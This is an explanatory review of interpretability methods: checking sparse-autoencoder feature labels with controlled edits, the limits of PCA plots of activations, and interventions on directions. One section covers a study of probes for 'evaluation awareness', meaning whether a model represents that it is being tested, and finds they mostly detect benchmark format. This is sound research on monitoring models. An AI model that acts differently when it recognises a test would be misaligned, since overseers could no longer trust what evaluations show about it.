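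$$\text{topic} = \frac{(8-1)+(7-0)}{2} = 7, \qquad \text{language} = \frac{(8-7)+(1-0)}{2} = 1 .$$

The feature responds mainly to Paris, so the label "French text" is wrong. Ordinary data could easily have hidden this. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of French and English texts. If 90% of the French texts and 10% of the English texts are about Paris, the mean activation is 7.3 on French text and 0.7 on English text. If we count the feature as active above 4, the label has a balanced accuracy of 0.9.

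All four combinations of language and topic are necessary. Suppose a feature's activation is 8 on French text about Paris and 0 on everything else. Translating a French passage about Paris into English would reduce the activation to 0, which would suggest that the feature responds to French text. Changing the topic of the same passage would also reduce it to 0, which would equally suggest that the feature responds to Paris. Only the full table shows that the feature requires both properties. The indirect object study used this kind of design to separate names from positions.

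### A probe that recognised the format of a test

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied this kind of test to a probe. Several studies had trained probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests, and had taken the probes' success as evidence that models represent whether they are being tested. But test questions, unlike ordinary requests, usually come in a fixed format such as multiple choice.

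Devbunova trained a standard probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and first messages from real chats with matching lengths. To fill in the other two combinations, a language model rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test served as casually worded test material. A second probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

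| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By the same arithmetic, a benchmark format raises the standard probe's share by about 97 percentage points, and coming from a test raises it by about 2. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

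Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the difference between testing and use seems too strong, despite the probe's apparent success. Each kind of prompt came from its own source, and the second probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. The dialogue lines are also a doubtful example of testing, since a single opening line need not suggest a test. The experiment is much stronger evidence against the standard probe's label than for the second probe's.

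Wording can be as misleading as format. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, they had the model write short stories in which characters experience each of 171 emotions, and derived one vector per emotion from the model's activations on those stories. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much of this kind of evidence could come from vocabulary alone. It replaced the model with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, and averaged them over each story. Although the stories were not allowed to name the emotion, this method picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8.3% for random guesses.

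Telling frightened stories from happy ones doesn't show that a model represents fear. *World Properties without World Models* suggests looking at another of the emotion study's tests, which varies one quantity and keeps the wording nearly constant. For example, two messages might differ only in how many hours a climber has been missing. An average of static word vectors can't explain why a feature labelled "fear" becomes steadily more active as the number rises.

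### Do features labelled "reasoning" respond to reasoning?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough application of these methods to SAE features. Earlier studies compared a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text, and called the features that differed most "reasoning features". But step-by-step solutions contain unusually many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so such a feature might respond only to those words.

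Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text. It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They chose candidates the way the earlier studies had. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means in units of standard deviation:

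$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}} .$$

Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features as candidates for each pairing of seven model and layer combinations with two collections of reasoning text. The models were two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. One collection contained solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the other contained answers to general questions. The candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 comparisons, so they did separate reasoning text from the comparison text.

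But the two collections mostly produced different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for each collection had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature that responds to reasoning in general should have ranked highly on both.

Next came the token injection test. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, and inserted a few of them into web text that involved no reasoning. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start of the passage, scattering them through it or inserting a three-token phrase. They then calculated Cohen's $d$ between the passages with and without the insertions, and classified each feature by its strongest result:

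| Category | Effect of the inserted tokens | Features out of 100, across the 14 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 23 to 66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6 to 16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14 to 25 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 10 to 55 |

Between 45 and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. Candidates in the older Gemma 2 models responded less. The share fell to 43% in two comparisons, and at most 8% of their candidates showed a large effect.

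The headline range includes features that responded only a little to tokens such as "therefore", and these features could respond much more to reasoning. Even a large response to the tokens doesn't rule out a separate response to reasoning. In the French example, the 7 on English text about Paris shows that the topic matters, but we need French text about something else to learn whether the language does too. The corresponding test here uses text that contains reasoning without the typical tokens, and Ma and colleagues tried it only on context-dependent features.

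The measured effect of injecting tokens also depends on whether activations are compared by mean or median. For one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, the candid features' mean activation was 416.5 on web text, 549.8 after injection and 558.3 on reasoning text, so injection closed almost the whole gap between web and reasoning text. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so by that measure injection closed only about a third of the gap.

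### Searching for counterexamples

The context-dependent features were the best remaining candidates. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 from each comparison, 248 in all, with a search run by Gemini 3 Pro:

1. Gemini read the feature's strongest tokens and passages and proposed what the feature detects.
2. It wrote five passages that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning. One of these counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum seen on reasoning text.
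3. It paraphrased five passages of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. One of these counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
4. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.
5. Gemini then judged from all this evidence whether the feature was genuine.

None of the 248 features was judged genuine, and 236 of these verdicts were made with high confidence. All 117 features that Ma and colleagues tested in three other models were also rejected.

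One feature was active on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away, but not on a plainer version of the same subtraction. It was also active on a description of stocking an office break room "effectively" and "thoroughly". Gemini described the feature as detecting first-person accounts of a procedure with adverbs like these. Another feature was active on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately." Gemini described this one as detecting the division of a task into separate steps.

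The sticker example is convincing because the paraphrase keeps the arithmetic. Other counterexamples are less clear. The same feature was active where a writer described working out which recent developments in AI to discuss. The apparent paraphrase begins by stating that generative AI is advancing rapidly. It keeps the conclusion but drops the deliberation, so a feature for reasoning should arguably have been inactive on it. Deciding how to pack china may also involve some reasoning. Gemini wrote the texts and gave the verdict, so its criteria for what counts as reasoning affected both.

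Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict, and it may exclude features that still deserve a label. The Arabic script feature is inactive on the common prefix "al-", so a determined search would find false negatives for it too. A useful control would run the same search on features with simple, well-supported labels. If most of those also failed, the finding that none of the 248 features met the definition would be weaker evidence about reasoning in particular.

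Their conclusion is also limited to single features chosen by comparing activations on two kinds of text. A feature could respond to both a cue and part of the reasoning, or the model could represent reasoning across many features, but neither would pass this test. In a small extra experiment, they steered the model with three of the candidates, which either left its accuracy on two hard benchmarks unchanged or lowered it. They don't treat this as evidence about the labels, because words that make a model write longer solutions can improve its scores whatever a feature represents.

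### Why sparsity may favour surface cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAE features to follow cues. They represent the activation on a passage of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that appears in most reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between passages of reasoning, including their phrasing and how they divide a problem into steps. It is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions, and its average squared length is 1. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the SAE already has one feature for each, so only the sparsity penalty can cause a loss. If $x_i$ is the activation's projection on direction $i$, the loss is lowest when the SAE sets the corresponding feature to

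$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

In other words, the penalty shortens every projection by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that were already shorter than that.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the variation is spread over 100 directions. The cue's projection falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length. A typical projection on each of the other directions is only 0.1. About 95% of these are shorter than 0.2 and disappear, and the rest keep about 1% of the variation's total squared length. With four directions instead of 100, a typical projection would be 0.5, and about half of the squared length would remain. In general, with $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$, the squared length that remains is on average at most

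$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features.

This argument depends on the model's assumption that the cue has its own direction and reasoning doesn't. If all reasoning also shared a stable direction, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The argument therefore shows what would happen if reasoning were spread out with no shared direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of how SAEs learn.

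### When a feature is silent on similar text

A search for false negatives stops once it finds a few, so it doesn't measure how often a feature misses text that it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using a label, so that a bad label couldn't make a good feature look unreliable. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When they included an automatically written label in the request, the new passages activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

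Most features did well, but some with seemingly good labels did not. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B whose labels had scored at least 0.9 in automated tests, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Someone who read only the strongest examples of such a feature would conclude that it detects, say, recipes with watermelon, although it is inactive on most of those recipes.

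To check whether the new passages were similar enough, human annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of these failures "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83% for real activating passages. Most of the failures therefore looked similar enough to people, though the model may respond to a difference that people don't notice.

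One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty can lead it to activate only the algebra feature on algebraic text. The mathematics feature then misses algebra, so "mathematics" is too broad a label for it. The neighbouring feature that covers "al-" may likewise keep the Arabic script feature from activating there.

Tian and colleagues could test only fairly common features that stayed active on shortened passages. Of the 10,000 features they sampled from this SAE, 2,061 qualified, so the results may not hold for rare features or those that depend on a long context. Sensitivity also does not measure false positives, so a feature that was active on every text would get a perfect score.

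A feature can also turn off because of how the SAE selects features, even if the model represents the property as before. Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied SAEs that keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026). Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four highest-scoring features score 9, 6, 4.1 and 4.0. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 4.0 and 4.1, the third feature turns off, although its score has hardly changed.

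When a text was reworded, features near the cutoff in SAEs for GPT-2 small dropped out 94.1% of the time, while those farthest above it dropped out 0.6% of the time. Rare features, active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs, were the most vulnerable to rewording. In a three-by-three experiment, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered their average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the number of features in the dictionary had almost no effect.

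The two studies differ on what makes features less reliable. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 to 0.85–0.87 as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to 1 million features, and that it rose slightly when more features were active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries, looked at rare features separately, and reworded texts instead of writing new ones, any of which could explain the difference. But both studies suggest that a feature's failure to activate on a paraphrase is better evidence against its label when the feature was well above the cutoff on the original text.

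A feature can stay active after rewording while its effect on the model's answer weakens, so activation alone can't support a label that also makes a claim about the feature's effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's activations in the indirect object task and found features for particular names. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the attention head that mattered most in the original circuit had nearly the same effect on the answer (0.96, compared with 1.02 before). The name features kept much the same activation patterns, but their effects on the answer weakened substantially.

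### How strong is the evidence for a description?

The invented "French text" feature shows why each step in Lamsiyah and colleagues' ranking of evidence for a description is stricter than the one before:

| Strength | Tested on | Result for the label "French text" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Selected examples | Fits, because the strongest examples are French |
| Moderate | New texts, both active and inactive | Balanced accuracy of 0.9 |
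| Stronger | Hard negatives, counterexamples and similar features | Fails on English text about Paris |

A hard negative is a text that resembles those that activate the feature but should not activate it if the label is right. Most automated scores provide only moderate evidence for a label such as "Paris", because they test it against random English passages, which would rarely mention Paris.

The label "Paris" would need new hard negatives, because the feature might respond to any European capital, to tourism or to the word "Paris" in the name of a town in Texas. For labels that name a language, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the script of a text and keeping its content, because features that seem to represent a language may instead respond to its script. Serbian would work well because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

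Lamsiyah and colleagues say that researchers should test the label "reasoning" by varying the verbal cues independently of the operation that the task requires. Ma and colleagues came close to doing this, but they applied the two halves of the test to different sets of features.

### Limits of edited text

Researchers can vary only the properties they think of, and they may not think of the one that matters. They also usually can't test every combination, since even ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024. Letting a language model propose counterexamples widens the search, but Gemini wrote its false positives to fit its own explanation of the feature. If that explanation missed an important property, most of the texts would miss it too. Finding no counterexample is therefore much less informative than finding one.

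Edits also tend to change more than one thing. Translating a passage, for example, changes both its words and the number of tokens. In Devbunova's experiment, a model rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions and at first filled in answers to some of them. The standard probe classified 55 to 70% of these rewrites as tests, and 94 to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers, so the added answers had been hiding part of the effect of the benchmark format.

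Measuring the other features can reveal such side effects. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had a language model rewrite passages to remove the property that one feature was supposed to represent. It then measured how much the rewrite changed that feature and how much it changed all the other active features. If the others changed just as much, the target feature's response would be weak evidence for its label. Small edits are less likely to cause this problem. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding context or wrapping a prompt in extra instructions changed the set of active features more than local edits did.

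Edited text may also be unlike anything the model normally processes. A feature might respond to the oddness of three stray tokens in front of a web page. In one of the Gemma 3 comparisons, putting the tokens at the start produced the largest effect for about 70% of features, so their position may have contributed too. Inserting tokens associated with other features would show how much any insertion changes the activation. Test texts written by a language model may instead be too alike, because they may all use similar phrasing. Minimal pairs written by people avoid that problem, but few people can write enough of them to test thousands of features.

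## What can dimensionality reduction show about how a concept is laid out?

Some concepts have many ordered values, such as the days of the week or the number of characters in a line. Tests of single features can't show how a model arranges these values relative to one another, so researchers compress activations from thousands of numbers to two or three, which they can plot. The plots often show striking shapes, but a shape can come from differences in vector length, smoothness in the data or how often words occur together. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the shape.

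### How principal component analysis works

The usual method is principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. A typical study has these steps:

1. Write $n$ prompts that vary one property, such as the day of the week, and keep the rest the same.
2. Record the activation $x_i$ for each prompt at a chosen layer and token.
3. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation $\mu$ from each one.
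4. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together:
$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$
5. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that $C$ stretches without turning, so that $C u_k = \lambda_k u_k$. These are the principal components, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along $u_k$.
6. Sort the components by variance, plot the activations' projections on the first two or three, and name each axis after whatever changes along it.

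The share of the variance that component $k$ explains is $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. Two polite requests are at (7, 4) and (6, 5), and two rude ones are at (4, 1) and (3, 2). The average is (5, 3), so the centred activations are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component points along (1, 1) and has a variance of 4.5, which is 90% of the total. The second points along (1, −1) and has a variance of 0.5. Both polite requests project to about 2.1 on the first component and both rude ones to about −2.1, so a researcher would probably name the axis "politeness". But PCA doesn't use the labels "polite" and "rude", and if the polite requests were also longer, "length" would fit just as well.

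Datasets with very different layouts can also have identical principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with three datasets: a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

### When the main axis is vector length

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents contradictions and paradoxes. The model classified 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and Lee recorded its activations just before it answered. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance. This doesn't show that one property of the statements dominated, because the component tracked the length of the activation vector almost exactly (correlation 0.99995). After Lee scaled every activation to length 1, the first component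 explained only 26.1%.

Differences in activation length can hide a property. Suppose two contradictions have activations (100, 1) and (140, 1), and two coherent statements have (100, −1) and (140, −1). The second number separates the contradictions from the coherent statements, but its variance is 1, compared with 400 for the first number. The first principal component would therefore explain 99.75% of the variance without separating the two groups.

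Lee's plots didn't show four stable clusters at any of the four depths examined. Yet a probe distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18. The probe may have picked up a difference other than coherence, since every coherent statement was a control written to match one of the problem cases. Still, the absence of clusters in a PCA plot is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a distinction.

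Scaling every activation to the same length isn't always the right correction, because length can also carry information, as it seems to for weekdays.

### Smooth data produce waves

Dyer and Kording were commenting on Shinn's 2023 finding that PCA can produce wave-shaped components from data that contain no waves. These "phantom oscillations," as Shinn called them, arise when data change smoothly over time or space, or when similar signals are shifted relative to one another.

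Suppose a model represents the words "freezing", "cold", "mild", "warm" and "hot" so that each step to the next word moves the activation the same distance in a new direction, perpendicular to all the earlier steps. The activations never turn back towards where they started. PCA nevertheless gives these positions, with each wave scaled to a height of 1:

| Component | Freezing | Cold | Mild | Warm | Hot |
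|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (65% of the variance) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| Second (18%) | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

The first row follows half a cosine wave and the second follows a whole one, so plotting one against the other gives a U shape. The second component is high at both ends only because it has to be perpendicular to the first and still vary as smoothly as possible. A researcher might name the axes "temperature" and "extremeness". The first name is reasonable, but nothing in the example represents extremeness.

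In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks' vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three components, and the researchers had to rule out phantom oscillations as the explanation. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. The networks' components also had other structure, including a split between even and odd numbers. Smoothness wouldn't produce this split, which separates every number from its neighbours.

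Kitouni and colleagues also set all but the first $k$ components to zero and ran the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components recovered most of its accuracy. This shows that those components carry the information the network needs, but not that the helical shape matters. Changing the shape tests that better. When they lengthened the helix, the predicted binding energies shifted by a constant amount, and when they widened it, the predictions curved downward more sharply.

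### Why the days of the week form a circle

Cyclic concepts produce a similar effect. Suppose the activation for each day of the week has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the activations for the days before and after it, and 0 with the rest. PCA needs only this table of dot products, because once the table is centred, its eigenvectors give the days' positions along the components.

Number the days from 0 to 6, let $a$ be a seventh of a full turn (about 51.4°), and give day $j$ the value $\cos(ja)$. Multiplying the table by this list of values replaces each one with itself plus half of each neighbour's value:

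$$\cos(ja) + \tfrac12\cos((j-1)a) + \tfrac12\cos((j+1)a) = (1+\cos a)\cos(ja).$$

The result is the same cosine wave, about 1.62 times as high, so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Plotting the cosine against the sine spaces the seven days evenly around a circle.

There are also pairs of waves that go around two or three times a week. Their eigenvalues are $1+\cos 2a \approx 0.78$ and $1+\cos 3a \approx 0.10$. Centring removes the only other pattern, in which every day has the same value. The circle therefore explains

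$$\frac{1.62}{1.62+0.78+0.10} \approx 65\%$$

of the centred variance. The example assumes only that neighbouring days are similar and that no day is special. A circle of weekdays therefore doesn't show that a model computes with angles.

Cyclic similarity could easily come from the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. For the names of months, this depended mainly on the time between the two months. They proved that when it depends only on the distance between evenly spaced items in a cycle, static word embeddings learned only from how often words occur together have sine and cosine components, as in the weekday example.

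The months formed a circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and the activations of a large language model closely matched the predicted shape. Years, which don't wrap around, formed an open curve. A static embedding doesn't calculate anything about dates, so its circle can't be a sign of calculation.

The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed all the data on how often months occur with each other. (They left the ambiguous word "May" out of this analysis.) Other words still contain information about the season, as "ski" does by occurring more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

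Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. Their theory also accounts for a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had recently found in language models.

### Does the model use the circle?

A model could still use a circle that comes from word statistics. Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested this by intervention in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They first grouped SAE features with similar directions and applied PCA to each group's reconstructions. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years formed circles. These usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured the overall intensity of the representation.

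They also asked whether such a plane is really one feature. Under their definition, it is not if it can be split into independent properties, as latitude and longitude might be, or into properties that never occur together, such as dog breeds. On a score based on this definition, the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups.

Engels and colleagues then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 had the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

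For the two stronger models, they intervened on the circle as follows:

1. Find the first five principal components of the activations at the day's token.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle, with each day at its own angle.
3. Move the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts.
4. Measure how far the model now prefers the answer for the new day.

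In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing all five components. Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to a grid of points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the angle determined which day the model used. The plane they had found from SAE features worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8, the original answer's logit fell 2.01 below the new answer's with the SAE plane, and 2.58 below with the fitted plane.

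The model can evidently use the circle to get the day for its calculation. But the intervention doesn't show that it adds two days by moving two steps around the circle. A model that divided the plane into seven slices and looked up a number for each would pass the same test.

In fact, Llama-3.1-8B does something closer to that. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Their evidence comes from patching between prompts, within small subspaces that they had trained to isolate the result:

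- Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". This worked for months about as reliably as the model answers such questions normally.
- Patching from a month question into an addition prompt made the model output the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. It never made the model output a month.
- Even when the model gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", this kind of patching produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

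The addition takes place at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that do it for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. At that token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The sum itself is represented by circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. A circle with period 10 tracks the last digit.

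These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own token, before the model copied it to the last token. "Day of the week" is a reasonable label for the circle they found, but "calendar arithmetic" would be wrong, at least in Llama.

### Do the spaces between the days mean anything?

When we draw a curve through seven plotted points, one for each day of the week, we may assume that the positions between the points are meaningful too. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral. Activations for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday.

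*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. In prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, changing the time of day moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved activations by similar amounts.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. When they moved it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, the prediction changed by one to two hours. The model therefore does represent time of day, but mostly outside the circle's plane.

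Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations in the gaps either. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved toward the centre as the prompt became more evenly split between the days. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt left no doubt about the day. Scaling these activations to a fixed length would have hidden this pattern.

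Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day's position and quickly between days, so the model seems to treat the circle as seven separate states. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, which may explain why an earlier study concluded that the circle was continuous. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names, though a weaker version remained without them. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might give different results.

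### Counting characters along a curve

The best evidence that a model computes with a curved shape comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line, although its input consists of tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and the first six components explained 95% of the variance. The model therefore doesn't represent the count along a single straight direction, even though a linear probe predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

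A curve has practical advantages over a straight line. On a line, 150 values would either be too close together to distinguish or need some very long vectors. A model can also rotate a curve with a simple multiplication, while it can only scale or shift a single number.

Ten sparse features together covered the curve, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The label "35 to 55 characters into the line" would be accurate for one of these features, but someone who read the ten labels separately could miss that the features all represent one quantity.

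The curve also ripples. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts farther away still are somewhat similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the ripples by taking 150 points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and using PCA to compress them into five dimensions. So the ripples, like the weekday circle, don't show how the model uses the shape. Three other results do:

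- Removing the main components of the curve from one early layer made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. Removing a random subspace served as the comparison.
- In one prompt, the current line was 42 characters long and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough.
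- One attention head rotates the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width. Before the rotation, the two sets of vectors have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward it is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full.

The last result provides evidence that the weekday studies lacked, because it comes from the head's own weights and shows an operation that depends on the shape of the curve. Other heads apply different rotations, and their combined output gives the number of characters remaining. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

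Gurnee and colleagues warn that removing a subspace found by PCA could also remove unrelated features that overlap with it. They consider this less likely here because the character count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features to share its directions. They also started with a quantity they could count exactly. A concept such as irony would have no obvious set of 150 values to average over.

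### Why components rarely match features

PCA can't return more components than the activation space has dimensions. A model that stores features in superposition has more features than dimensions, so PCA can't give each feature its own axis. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, suppose one feature is present at a time, each equally often and at the same strength. The variance is then the same in every direction, so it doesn't determine which pair of axes PCA returns, and no pair could match all three features.

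When feature directions overlap, principal components can mix the features even if there are enough dimensions to separate them. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and directions 60 degrees apart. The first component points midway between them and explains 75% of the variance, and the second measures the difference between them. Neither component matches a single feature, and a label for the first would probably mention both properties.

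The axes also depend on the prompts. With the calendar questions that Engels and colleagues used, the circle appeared in the first two components at many layers. Gupta and colleagues varied the clock time as well as the day, so their first component mostly tracked the time, and the circle appeared in the second and third. A plot of only the first two components would have shown just one of the circle's two dimensions.

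The plot depends even on the proportions of different prompts. If 2% of the prompts are formal instead of half, the variance due to formality is only about 8% as large, and formality may drop out of the plot although the model represents it exactly as before.

A layout found with one prompt template may not hold for another. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to, for example, the feelings a word evokes. The change of context altered the layout because the words moved in only partly similar directions. A typical word moved at an angle of roughly 40 to 50 degrees to the average movement, and the first component of the movements explained only 7 to 15% of their variance. Weekdays were more stable when Gupta and colleagues swapped the day at the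 end of excerpts from real web pages. The preceding text mostly moved all seven days together and left the circle intact.

PCA has done poorly in benchmarks that test whether its directions correspond to named concepts. Barez and colleagues report that it did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, both at detecting concepts and at steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, uses a language model to rate from 0 to 2 how well a text incorporates the intended concept. PCA has beaten SAEs in some tests of where a model stores particular information, but it generally does worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples. Barez and colleagues recommend PCA for small studies and as a baseline.

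These results are unsurprising, since PCA doesn't use the concept's name or any labelled examples, and the concept may account for little of the variance. They are weaker evidence about PCA's value for finding layouts, because a benchmark that scores one direction at a time would not measure whether a method discovers that seven weekdays form a circle or that 150 character counts lie along a curve.

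## Does intervening on a direction settle what it means?

The weekday and line-break studies used interventions to show that a model uses a shape, and researchers test single directions in the same way. They change how strongly a direction is present and rerun the model to see how the direction can affect the output, which observation alone can't show. These tests often expose wrong labels. But a successful edit is usually consistent with several labels, and it may work through a mechanism that the unedited model never uses.

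### What an edit adds to observation

An activation can go along with a behaviour just because something earlier causes both, so researchers keep the prompt fixed and change only the activation. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the common edits are:

| Edit | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | Does the output depend on the direction here? |
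| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | What does more (or less) of the direction do? |
| Patching | $h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$ | Does the amount from another prompt, with activation $h_s$, bring that prompt's answer with it? |

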